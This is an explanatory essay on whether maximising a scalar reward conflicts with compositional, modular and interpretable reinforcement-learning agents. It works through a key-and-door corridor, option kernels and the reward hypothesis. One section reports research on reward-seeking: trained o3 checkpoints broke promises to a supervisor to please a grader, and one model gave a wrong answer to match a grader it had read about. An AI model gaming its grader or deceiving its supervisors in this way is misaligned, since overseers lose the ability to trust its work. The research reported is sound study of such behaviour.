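# Whether reward maximisation conflicts with compositional, modular and interpretable agents

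## Reward, skills, and what the three properties mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a single number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models.

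People who build reward-maximising agents usually want more from them than a high score. They want an agent to be compositional, so that it can open doors in a new building without relearning the skill; modular, so that an engineer can repair one skill without damaging the others; and interpretable, so that whoever is responsible for it can know what it is about to do. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that reward maximisation conflicts with all three properties. Richard Sutton, David Silver and others hold that one reward is enough to express any goal. Many researchers in hierarchical and modular reinforcement learning keep the reward but divide the agent, or the reward itself, into parts.

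### A corridor with a key and a door

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right. It starts on square 2. A key lies on square 1, a locked door fills square 4, and square 5 is the goal. The agent picks up the key by stepping onto it, and can then open the door from square 3. Its actions are left, right and open. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Everything else earns 0, including picking up the key and opening the door.

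The corridor is a simplified version of the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a standard test that also gives a reward only for final success. According to its documentation, the task is difficult for classical algorithms because the reward is so sparse. An agent that moves at random gets no reward until it happens to do everything in the right order.

The state is whatever the agent needs to know about the present to predict what its actions will do. In the corridor, the state consists of the agent's square, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. The square alone is not enough because going right from square 3 is useless while the door is locked. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities.

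Discounting makes early reward worth more than late reward. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the quantity the agent tries to make large is the expected value of the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, or under the best one. The quickest route from the start takes six actions and the reward arrives on the sixth, so with γ = 0.9 the starting state has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The table shows the agent's progress along that route. Its last column is for a different task in the same corridor, in which opening the door earns the reward and ends the episode, much as in Farama Foundation's *Unlock*.

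| Square | Key held | Door | Best action | Value, reward at the goal | Value, reward for opening the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | locked | left | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 1 | yes | locked | right | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 2 | yes | locked | right | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3 | yes | locked | open | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 3 | yes | open | right | 0.90 | episode over |
| 4 | yes | open | right | 1.00 | episode over |

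Nobody has to trace whole routes to find these numbers. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it. For the best policy it reads

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. On square 3 with the key and a locked door, opening earns nothing at once and leads to a state worth 0.9, so the value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suppose now that the lock sticks and opening works only 80% of the time. The equation becomes v = 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × v), and the value drops to 0.79.

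An agent that knows the transition probabilities can start from arbitrary guesses and apply the equation to every state until the values stop changing. This is infeasible for large problems, so the agent instead estimates values from experience or adjusts its policy directly to raise the expected return, usually with a neural network in place of a table. A monolithic policy is a single network that maps observations to actions, with no designed internal divisions.

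### Options and hierarchy

A person would describe the six actions as three steps: get the key, open the door, go to the goal. Hierarchical reinforcement learning gives the agent units of that size. The usual formal unit is the option. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, defines an option by three components: the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for fetching the key could start anywhere on the near side of the door while the agent has no key. Its policy is to go left, and it stops once the agent has the key. A higher-level policy chooses among options and, in the simplest scheme, chooses the next one only after the current one finishes.

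To plan with options, an agent needs a model of each one. The model gives the states where the option is likely to end, discounted for the time it takes, and the discounted reward it collects on the way. In the corridor, fetching the key takes one step and contributes a factor of 0.9. Opening the door from square 1 takes three steps and contributes 0.9³ = 0.729. Walking to the goal takes two steps and collects the reward on the second, so the reward is worth 0.9 when the walk begins. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.59, the same value as in the table, but the agent reaches it with three decisions instead of six. In bigger problems, a few choices among options can replace hundreds of single-step choices.

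Hierarchical agents still use reward. A common way to train the key-fetching option is to have it maximise an internal reward for getting the key, although designers can also write an option as code or derive it from demonstrations. If nobody supplies the options, the agent has to discover them, and Klissarov and colleagues caution that this can take more data and computation than solving the original problem directly. Discovering options is worthwhile mainly when the agent will face many tasks that share parts.

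### Compositionality, modularity and interpretability

Klissarov and colleagues define modularity as an agent's ability to reuse the solution to a subtask without concern for exactly how it solved that subtask. Compositionality means that the agent can recombine such solutions to solve a wide range of more complex problems. They compare this to a software library, where a programmer can update or debug one function locally. This suggests testing modularity in practice by checking whether an engineer can replace or retrain one part without reworking the rest.

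They treat interpretability, meaning whether people can understand what or how the agent has learned, as a separate benefit and note that not all hierarchical methods provide it. Ringstrom and Schrater ask more specifically that the quantities an agent plans with show which events it might cause. Together, the two accounts require that a person can work out from the agent's internal quantities what it expects to cause and why it acts as it does.

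The properties often travel together, which makes it easy to treat them as one. They do come apart.

A single large network can be compositional without being modular or interpretable. Suppose a network receives a written instruction along with its view of the corridor, and in training it fetched red keys and opened blue doors. If it can also fetch a blue key and open a red door, pairings it never met in training, it is compositional. But all its skills share the same weights, so retraining it on doors may damage what it does with keys, and an observer can't tell what its activations mean.

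An agent with two networks can be modular without being compositional or interpretable. One network turns the camera image into 32 numbers, and the other turns those numbers into movements. An engineer can fit a new camera and retrain only the first network to produce the same 32 numbers. But this arrangement doesn't help the agent combine old solutions into new ones, and the 32 numbers have no names to tell a person what they represent.

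*Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a short list of rules for grid worlds of this kind. The list is interpretable but not compositional or modular. If a key is in view, the agent picks it up if possible and otherwise moves towards it. If a door is in view, the agent opens it if possible and otherwise moves towards it. If the goal is in view, the agent moves towards it. The agent must not walk into walls or lava. Anyone can read these rules and predict what the agent will do. But the rules depend on one another, because the door rule achieves nothing until the agent has the key. A new task, such as leaving the key in place, would also mean rewriting the list.

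Compositionality is the hardest of these to pin down. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, start from the everyday definition, on which the structure of an expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. They object that any function from parts to whole satisfies it, even one that assigns meanings arbitrarily, as idioms do. Their replacement is a ratio:

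C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

Here Z is a representation, such as the activations of one layer of a network across many inputs. K(Z) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Z, and K(Z | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Z given W, a description of Z in discrete symbols. The ratio is high when the representation is complex but a simple rule can build it from its parts. It can be estimated but not computed exactly. The definition covers representations, but the objection also applies to skills. An agent that stores a separate solution for every pair of subtasks can handle all the pairs without combining anything. Compositionality is also a matter of degree, so simply saying that an agent has it or lacks it probably leaves out a lot.

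### Three claims that the dispute runs together

The statement that reward maximisation conflicts with these properties can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

The mathematical claim is that value functions do not carry the structure an agent would need. Proof and counterexample can settle most of this claim. In the table, the best action in each of the four states that both tasks share is the same whether the reward is at the goal or at the door, yet every value differs. Neither column of values shows that the tasks have this behaviour in common. A single value also combines probability and time, which a person would want to keep separate, since 0.59 could mean certain success in six steps or a 59% chance of success in one. Ringstrom and Schrater base their case on these limitations and propose eliminating the reward function altogether.

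The training claim is that optimising one number does not produce reusable or readable parts inside a network. A theorem about value functions cannot prove or disprove this, because a network may store much more than values. For example, it could develop a distinct key-fetching circuit because that circuit is useful in many of its training tasks. The training claim could also hold even if the mathematical claim is false, because suitable structure could exist in theory without training ever finding it. To evaluate the training claim, researchers have to look inside trained networks or test them on new combinations of tasks.

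The performance claim is that structure imposed from outside lowers the reward an agent obtains. Klissarov and colleagues give a theoretical reason, which is that single actions can always express an optimal policy, while a fixed set of options may exclude it. In their example, an agent with a ready-made skill for opening doors does not have to learn the movements, but if a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the skill may fail where a more flexible policy would have succeeded. However, an agent with good options often learns from far less data, so the comparison depends on how much data and computation each agent gets.

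The performance claim also affects how much the other two matter. If structure reduces reward only slightly, designers can add it by hand and need not care much whether training would have produced it unaided. They would face steady pressure to leave it out if it reduced reward a lot.

### Reward as a signal and reward as an aim

All three claims are about maximising reward, which can mean two things. A training algorithm uses reward as a signal to change the agent, and the trained agent may or may not also pursue reward. An argument about what a reward-maximising planner must store applies to a trained network only if the network plans for reward.

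*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. It argues that we should not expect ordinary training to produce one. When an agent fetches the key, opens the door and receives its reward, the update strengthens whatever computations led to those actions, such as recognising keys and moving towards them. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the agent was already having them. Training does select for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, so this selection is not a reason to expect a reward optimizer.

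The essay addresses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without a model of the environment. In a tiny world like the corridor, an algorithm that sweeps through every state provably reaches a reward-maximising policy. Turner accepts such theorems but argues that their conditions do not hold in the real world, where agents cannot try everything. The essay does not settle what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model already trained on text about reward.

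An experiment with keys shows that an agent can learn to pursue something other than what it is rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes where it used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although surplus keys earned nothing and the delay lowered its discounted return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar environment, and its analysis suggests that training fails to correct the habit because the two goals lead to clearly different behaviour only where keys are plentiful. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues keys for their own sake still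 ends up opening chests, so its behaviour barely differs from what the designers intended.

Newer evidence suggests that language models can come to aim for reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They trained two copies of a checkpoint further on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's outputs, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other was taught the reverse. Both were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. At a late checkpoint, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%, compared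 with 40% and 24% at an early checkpoint. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences tended to grow during training, while that of other authorities' preferences changed comparatively little.

This makes it hard to maintain that reward only ever works as a signal, but it still falls short of Turner's reward optimizer. A model that breaks its promise to finish the task gets both the completed task and the reward, so it never has to choose between them. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for a random odd number, and the model noticed a stray note describing a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues picked that transcript by hand as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

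## The case that maximising reward destroys structure

The argument grew out of planning problems with deadlines. Ringstrom and Schrater (2019), in *Constraint Satisfaction Propagation*, imagine a detective who must question two witnesses before they leave town in the morning, then arrest two suspects before they flee in the evening. The witnesses must come first because the detective needs their evidence to interrogate the suspects. A reward that depends only on the detective's location cannot depend on this order, so the state must also include a record of every goal achieved so far, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of goals. A value function for one case is also hard to take apart and reuse in the next. They describe this as a "tension between reward maximization and task generalization". They propose computing, for each location, the probability of reaching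 a given person before a given deadline. The detective can reuse these probabilities when a new case requires a different order of visits.

Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate (2020), in *Jump Operator Planning*, stored a shortest-path policy for every location, along with a summary of where each policy starts and ends. For a new task the agent only relabels the stored policies, so the route to a particular square becomes the skill of fetching an axe or collecting water. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each new task with nine sub-goals took about two milliseconds once the policies existed, whereas ordinary value iteration over every combination of location and completed sub-goals had to solve each task from scratch. Reuse therefore saves a lot of computation, but the comparison doesn't show that reward was the obstacle, because the faster method also minimised a total cost and used value functions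 to measure it.

Ringstrom (2022), in *Reward is not Necessary*, went further and designed an agent with no reward signal. The 2025 paper by Ringstrom and Schrater develops that work into a more general theory of options. In a talk summarised in SensorimotorAI's *RL Debates 6*, Ringstrom likened value functions to scorecards, because they compress a detailed account of where and when things happen into one number.

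### What a value function leaves out

Ringstrom and Schrater object that the values of separate options do not add up to the value of the whole task. In the corridor, suppose each of the three options earns its own reward of 1 when it succeeds. Fetching the key succeeds with the first action, so it is worth 1. Opening the door from square 1 is worth 0.81, and walking from square 3 to the goal is worth 0.9. The sum is 2.71, but the whole task is worth 0.59. A planner can get 0.59 by multiplying the discount factors in the option models, but that calculation does not use the three values.

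According to Ringstrom and Schrater, nobody knows how to find the true value of a problem with sparse rewards and many variables by optimising a value function for each option and adding the results. They do not prove that this method is impossible.

Ringstrom and Schrater make an exception for costs. Suppose every step costs 1 and the agent minimises the total cost of reaching the goal. The three options cost 1, 3 and 2, which add up to the correct total of 6. If every action has a certain outcome, this kind of value function gives the exact time to the goal, and an infinite cost marks a goal the agent cannot reach. They show that the value function then contains the same information as their option kernel. Ringstrom and colleagues had already used such costs in 2020 to choose among stored policies. The objection is therefore strongest when outcomes are uncertain.

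Uncertainty matters because a sum of rewards does not preserve which event happened or when. Suppose an agent has two skills for reaching a hut. Skill A always arrives at time 4. Skill B arrives at time 2 with probability 0.81, and otherwise falls into a ravine at time 1. Time counts from 0, as in the corridor, so a reward at time t is discounted t times. With a reward of 1 at the hut and a discount factor of 0.9, skill A is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 and skill B is worth 0.81 × 0.9² = 0.6561.

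Now suppose that the agent carries water for only three steps. Skill A always fails, and skill B works 81% of the time.

| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.6561 | 0.6561 |
| Success, in the option kernel | hut at time 4, probability 1 | hut at time 2, probability 0.81 |
| Failure, in the option kernel | none | ravine at time 1, probability 0.19 |
| Chance of arriving before the water runs out | 0 | 0.81 |

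An agent that has kept only the values cannot choose between the skills. If it had kept the option kernels, it could discard every arrival after time 3 and add up the rest.

A defender of reward maximisation can answer that the designer left the water supply out of the state. If the state had included it from the start, skill A would have had a value of 0 and the agent would have chosen correctly. But the agent would have had to recompute its values over every combination of location and water level. The loss therefore does little harm to an agent with one fixed task and a complete description of its state, but it does harm an agent that finds out about the water after learning its skills, which is the kind of agent that needs reusable skills.

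Penalties cause a similar problem. Suppose there is no discounting, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and touching fire gives a reward of −1. A skill that reaches the goal 90% of the time and burns the agent 10% of the time has a value of 0.8. A skill that reaches the goal 80% of the time and otherwise stops safely has the same value. An engineer who has to keep the risk of fire below 5% can approve only the second skill, but can't tell from the values which one it is.

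The remaining objection is that a value function applies only to one fixed reward. The corridor table gave a small example of this, where moving the reward from the goal to the door changed every value. Ringstrom and Schrater argue that the problem is much worse in worlds with many variables, where the reward is hard to specify and both the agent's needs and the world's rules keep changing.

The Alignment Forum post *Reward is not necessary* reproduces a passage from Ringstrom's 2022 paper with a related example. In some video games a character can carry at most 999 coins. An agent that treats wealth as a reward to accumulate would keep adding coins past the limit, whereas a state variable for the purse can stop at 999. The agent can also use that variable in a later task, such as working out whether it can afford an item. This is a good reason to represent wealth as part of the state, but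 a reward-maximising agent can do that too. The example therefore counts against treating wealth as a running total, but doesn't settle whether maximising reward causes the problem.

Ringstrom and Schrater themselves describe a way to recover the missing information from an agent trained on reward. They calculate the transition probabilities that result from following its policy, and then the probability of first reaching each rewarded or penalised state at each time. They call the result a makeshift option kernel. It requires an extra calculation for every policy, and it may not sum to 1 if the policy can run forever without reaching any such state. After this calculation, the value functions "provide no useful information" and the agent can discard them. The policy and the model of the world therefore still contain the information that the value function has lost.

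### Goals and constraints in place of reward

In their own method, the designer supplies the states, actions and transition probabilities as usual, but replaces the reward with two functions. The goal function f_g(x, a) gives the probability that action a in state x achieves the goal. The constraint function f_c(x, a) gives the probability that the action violates no constraint, so 0 marks a forbidden action and 1 a safe one.

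The corridor's sticky lock can illustrate both. The goal is to open the door from square 3, and each attempt works with probability 0.8. Suppose that each attempt also has a 10% chance of snapping the key, whether or not the lock gives way, and that a snapped key counts as a violation. Then f_g = 0.8 and f_c = 0.9. The two functions combine into the probabilities of succeeding now and of being able to carry on:

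f₁ = f_g × f_c = 0.72

f₂ = (1 − f_g) × f_c = 0.18

The remaining 0.10 is the probability of a violation. The feasibility of a state, written κ, is the highest probability of eventually achieving the goal without first violating a constraint. It satisfies an equation much like the Bellman equation for values:

κ(x) = maxₐ [ f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) ]

In words, the agent can succeed now, or carry on safely and succeed later. If the lock sticks and the key survives, the agent is still on square 3, so κ = 0.72 + 0.18κ and the feasibility is about 0.88. If the key never snapped, the feasibility would be 1, because the door always opens eventually. In the earlier example, the same sticky lock lowered the value from 0.81 to 0.79, because discounting makes a delayed reward count for less.

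Without a discount factor, the equation can have more than one solution. If an agent can stand still at no risk, the equation for standing still becomes κ = κ, which any number satisfies. Ringstrom and Schrater deal with this by setting every feasibility to 0 at the start and applying the equation repeatedly, so a state's feasibility rises only if the agent can reach the goal from it.

The agent considers expected time to success only when several actions give the same feasibility, and then it picks the fastest. It would therefore choose a thousand-step route with a 91% chance of success over a two-step route with a 90% chance. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their method encourages overly cautious policies, and they leave a better-calibrated treatment of risk to future work. A designer who uses reward can adjust the balance between speed and the chance of success by changing the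 discount factor or the size of a penalty.

Feasibility is itself a single number, and it looks much like an undiscounted value with a reward of 1 for success, so a sceptic may ask whether the reward has really gone. But the agent does not stop at this number. It also builds an option kernel, written η, with one part for success and one for failure. The success part follows from the same reasoning as before, now with time included:

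η⁺(x_f, t | x) = f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) η⁺(x_f, t − 1 | x′)

This is the probability that an option starting in state x will achieve its goal in state x_f at time t. To succeed in t steps, the agent has to get through the present step without any decisive event and then succeed in t − 1 steps from wherever it lands. At time 0 the probability is f₁. The failure part has the same form but starts from 1 − f_c, the probability of a violation. For the lock, the kernel looks like this:

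| Attempt | Door opens, key intact | Key snaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| 4 or later | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.878 | 0.122 |

The total for success equals the feasibility, and the totals for success and failure add up to 1. To guarantee this in general, Ringstrom and Schrater add a rule that an option also ends in failure as soon as the agent enters a state from which it can't reach the goal. Every run of an option therefore ends in either success or failure. They base their claim to interpretability on this, because a person can look up how likely each outcome is and when it would happen.

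### Chaining options

Two option kernels combine by the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation, a standard rule for the probabilities of a random process that passes through an intermediate state. If the agent follows option 1 and then option 2, the kernel for the pair is

η₁₂(x₂, t | x) = Σ η₂(x₂, t − t₁ | x₁) η₁(x₁, t₁ | x)

where the sum runs over every state x₁ in which option 1 may end and every time t₁ at which it may end there. Suppose the agent takes skill B to the hut and then climbs from the hut to a summit. The climb takes one step with probability 0.5 and three steps with probability 0.4, and it fails with probability 0.1. The agent then reaches the summit at time 3 with probability 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405 and at time 5 with probability 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.324. It fails somewhere along the way with probability 0.271. If night falls at time 4, the plan has a 40.5% chance of working.

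The result is another option kernel, so without any retraining the agent can chain it with further options or treat the whole sequence as a single skill. This is a strong form of compositionality, but it depends on accurate kernels. If the stored probability for the climb is wrong, the error will carry over to every plan that includes the climb.

Ringstrom and Schrater contrast their kernels with the successor representation, an older way of separating predictions from reward. For a given policy, it records how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted:

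S = I + γP + γ²P² + …

P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the starting state. Multiplying S by a list of rewards, one for each state, gives the policy's value function. If the rewards change, the agent only has to multiply S by the new list. This partly answers the complaint about fixed rewards. Neuroscientists have also used the representation to model how animals plan.

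Ringstrom and Schrater reply that the discount is built into S and cannot be separated out. Skills A and B have the same entry for the hut, 0.6561, provided that the journey ends there. The entries also count visits and do not distinguish success from failure. An agent cannot combine the representations for reaching the hut and for climbing to the summit into one for doing both. They add that tracking visits to every state is unrealistic in large worlds, and that a planner only needs to know how each option ends. These are fair criticisms of the successor representation as a tool for chaining skills, but they matter less for its original purpose, evaluating one policy under many different rewards.

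### Splitting a large world into separate predictions

The paper's main example is a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend on the far side of a mountain range. It needs a key to open a door in the pass, and it has to drink from a lake to avoid dying of thirst.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. With 400 map squares, 20 hydration levels and three items to collect, there would be 400 × 20 × 8 = 64,000 states. Ten more yes-or-no variables would raise the total to over 65 million. Computing an option kernel or a value function over all of them is impractical.

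In the badger's world, the variables affect one another only at certain points. Ringstrom and Schrater describe these connections with an affordance function, which gives the probability that an action in a particular place changes another variable. Drinking at the lake restores hydration, for example, and taking the honey switches an item from "not held" to "held". Everywhere else, the variables follow a default, in which hydration drops a little at each step and the items stay as they are.

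Their factorisation theorem exploits this. In the simplest case, where the badger neither dies of thirst nor triggers any other decisive event before the option ends, the kernel for the whole world is a product:

η(z_f, x_f, t | z, x) = η(x_f, t | x) × ρ₁(z₁,f | z₁, t) × … × ρₙ(zₙ,f | zₙ, t)

Here x is the badger's square, z₁ to zₙ are the other variables, and the subscript f marks their final values. The first factor is an option kernel for movement on the map alone. Each ρ predicts the value of one other variable after t steps of its default behaviour. The general version of the theorem also covers decisive events in the other variables, by calculating, for each time, the probability that the first event of any kind happens then.

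Suppose the route to the key takes six steps with probability 0.9 and hydration falls by one level per step. A badger that sets out at hydration level 10 has a 90% chance of reaching the key at level 4. If it sets out at level 5, the planner can reject the option immediately. Neither case requires computing a separate policy for each hydration level.

The theorem holds only if the goal and constraint functions break up into a separate factor for each variable. A rule such as "never be both thirsty and next to the fire" does not break up this way, because it forbids a combination whose parts are each allowed alone. The goal of each option must also depend only on the badger's place and action. Finally, the badger must not disturb the defaults until the option reaches its goal. On the way to the key, for example, it may not drink or pick anything up, even if it passes the lake, so drinking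 has to be a separate option.

Under these conditions, the planner can predict the other variables from the length of the journey alone. The proof is by induction. If the product is correct after one round of updating the feasibilities, it is also correct after the next.

Where the defaults vary by location, the planner has to divide the world into regions and treat each one separately. Ringstrom and Schrater demonstrate this with an agent that warms up in a hot region and cools down in a cold one. It can't walk straight to its goal without overheating, so it detours through the cold region and re-enters the hot one closer to the goal. This works well with two regions, but if the defaults changed on almost every square, the planner could factorise very little.

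Ringstrom and Schrater also base their claim to modularity on the factorisation. If the badger falls ill and loses water faster, an engineer replaces the prediction for hydration and leaves the movement kernels unchanged. They also separate places from their meaning by giving each place features, such as "lake", and linking those features to effects. The agent can then reuse the same walking option for a new task in which the square holds something else. A value function for the whole world would combine all of this, so an engineer would have to recompute it after any of these changes.

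### Searching for a plan

The agent uses each option's kernel to plan by tree search. From its current state, it predicts the state that each available option would lead to, then repeats this from each predicted state until it finds a sequence of options that completes the task. It drops any branch that can no longer succeed.

An agent can drop branches early by solving part of the problem in the abstract. The badger has to take the key before the honey and flowers, because their smell would wake the bear that guards the key. From this rule alone, the agent can work out that any plan starting with honey will fail, without considering the map. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that, for suitable goals and constraints, the feasibility of the abstract problem is never lower than that of the full one, so if the abstract problem is impossible, the full one is too. The reverse does not hold, since the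 rules may allow a task while a wall blocks the only route. The agent can reuse these abstract solutions on any new map where the same rules apply.

Two further theorems give conditions under which the search is certain to find a solution if one exists. If every action has a deterministic outcome, it is enough to have an option for ending in each state with each possible action. This is almost true by definition, since these options let the agent perform any sequence of actions, but the set is huge to search through. The second theorem is more useful. If the other variables change only when the agent acts on them, options for just the places where the agent can change something are enough. The badger's problem does not meet this condition, because its hydration falls whether it acts or not.

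Tree search can still become very slow. In another of their examples, an agent earns a dollar each time it collects passengers from two hotels and drives them to the airport, and it needs ten dollars to get into a bar. With three options and thirty choices to make, the tree has 3³⁰ branches, or about 200 trillion. If the agent chains the three options into a single skill and adds it as a fourth option, it needs only ten choices, and the tree has 4¹⁰ branches, or about a million. But someone has to know which sequence is worth chaining. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that the search can grow exponentially even in worlds that change only when the agent acts, and they hope better pruning will help.

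The honey badger example combines all these parts. The badger moves in the intended direction 95% of the time, and it faces fire on the map and the risk of thirst. The best sequence of options the search found completes the task with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7.

This is a persuasive demonstration of interpretability. Before the badger moves, a person can see that the plan will probably fail and follow the risk from one option to the next. Ringstrom and Schrater also show two rejected plans. In one, the badger chooses a goal that makes the rest of the task impossible under the rules, and in the other it is certain to die of thirst. An agent with only a value function could not give its operator this information.

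It is much weaker as a demonstration of competence. One reason may be that the plan is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes the sequence of options in advance and doesn't adjust it to what happens. A badger that slips several times on the way to the key might do better to turn back and drink. A closed-loop plan would allow that, but Ringstrom and Schrater give no way to compute one when outcomes are uncertain. They call this an important problem for future work.

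They also do not run a reward-maximising agent on the same task. They argue that this comparison is difficult because the standard equations cannot solve such problems efficiently. That may be right for exact methods that cover every state, but engineers rarely use those in large worlds, and an agent that learned an approximate policy from reward might have a success rate above or below 30%. Without that comparison, the demonstration cannot show how much the structure raises or lowers performance.

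All the demonstrations take place in small worlds with discrete states, and the agent knows the rules in advance, including where the lake is, what drinking does and which variables matter. A robot with a camera would have to learn these things, which is much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning. Ringstrom and Schrater suggest that researchers train neural networks to produce factorisations like theirs. They accept that maximising reward could in principle lead a network to develop such structure by itself, but say it is unclear whether current methods will do so.

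### Where the goals come from

Replacing rewards with goals raises the question of who chooses the goals. In the examples so far, the designer does. Ringstrom and Schrater want the agent to be able to choose its own, and for this they use empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of actions can carry about the state that results:

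E(x) = max I(A ; X | x)

Here A is a sequence of actions, X is the resulting state, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the maximum is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about.

On square 3 of the corridor, an agent without the key can move left or stay where it is. That gives two possible results after one action, so the empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With the key, the agent can also open the door, which makes three possible results and about 1.6 bits. Having the key on this square is therefore worth about 0.6 bits of empowerment, without anyone having to assign a reward to it.

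But on square 2, a single action has three possible results with or without the key, so the key appears worthless there. Considering longer action sequences would fix this, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Ringstrom and Schrater instead measure empowerment over sequences of options. In their grid world, the key had value only close to the door when they used single actions, but across the whole map when they used options.

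The agent can then choose the plan that is expected to increase its empowerment most. This is why the agent that Ringstrom designed in 2022 stays alive. Its body can fall into a state that it can never leave, where it would have no control over anything, so it plans ahead to avoid that state. In the talk summarised by SensorimotorAI, Ringstrom similarly explained the panic of losing a passport as a sudden collapse in the number of futures a person can reach.

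Empowerment explains why a key or a passport would matter to an agent even if nobody specified that it should, but it is less convincing as a complete source of goals. The badger's errand brings honey and flowers to a friend, and the definition gives the friend's pleasure no weight unless it also increases the badger's control. Control is also an awkward goal for an AI system. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a similar quantity, based on how well an agent could do on average across a wide range of reward functions, and treats pursuing it as dangerous.

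The agent still maximises a single number, its empowerment, when it chooses its goals. Ringstrom and Schrater see an important difference from maximising reward, because the agent calculates empowerment from its own model of the world and does not receive it from outside.

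## The case that one scalar reward is enough

The reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that whatever we mean by a goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made a stronger claim, about abilities as well as goals. They proposed that we can understand perception, memory, planning, language and the other parts of intelligence as serving the pursuit of reward.

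*Reward is Enough*, a McGill University lecture based on the paper of the same name, gives the example of a squirrel whose only aim is to avoid hunger. To do well, it has to recognise good nuts, choose where to store them and remember the places later, but none of these skills needs its own goal.

The lecture also contains a reply to people who want to build agents from separate parts. AI researchers traditionally gave each ability its own goal, and then had great difficulty combining them. In Go, they worked separately on recognising shapes, local tactics and endgames. The program AlphaGo had only the goal of winning, and it learned all of these abilities as aspects of one style of play. On this view, a common reward makes the parts fit together. AlphaGo is mixed evidence for this, because its designers also gave it a tree search, and a program can play endgames well without storing that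 skill in a form that can be extracted and reused. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether reward alone produces reusable parts.

Sutton's position is more modest than the paper's title. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview about the paper, Sutton said that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". An agent also needs a model, which takes a state and a way of behaving and gives the resulting state. This model is close to Ringstrom and Schrater's option kernel, but leaves out the timing. Both sides therefore want agents to have models of their skills, but disagree about whether reward should define the task and shape the skills. Sutton seems less concerned about interpretability, and said that the explanations people give for their own behaviour are generally not true.

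Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the hypothesis descends from the self-interested "economic man" of political economy and overlaps with radical behaviourism. Sutton had already answered the comparison with behaviourism in the interview, saying that reinforcement learning researchers study what goes on inside the mind, which behaviourists refused to discuss. This dispute is about whether reward can explain natural intelligence and has little bearing on whether an agent's parts are reusable or interpretable.

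### The axioms behind a scalar reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, turned the claim about goals into a theorem. They represent a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that produce one history or another with fixed probabilities. Four of their axioms come from the standard theory of expected utility:

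- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

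Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility function u, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. We could already define the reward for each step as the increase in utility it brings. But that reward might depend on the whole history, which an agent would have to remember to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

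For that, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about time, which they call temporal γ-indifference. They state it as an indifference between two lotteries, but it is easier to read in terms of utility:

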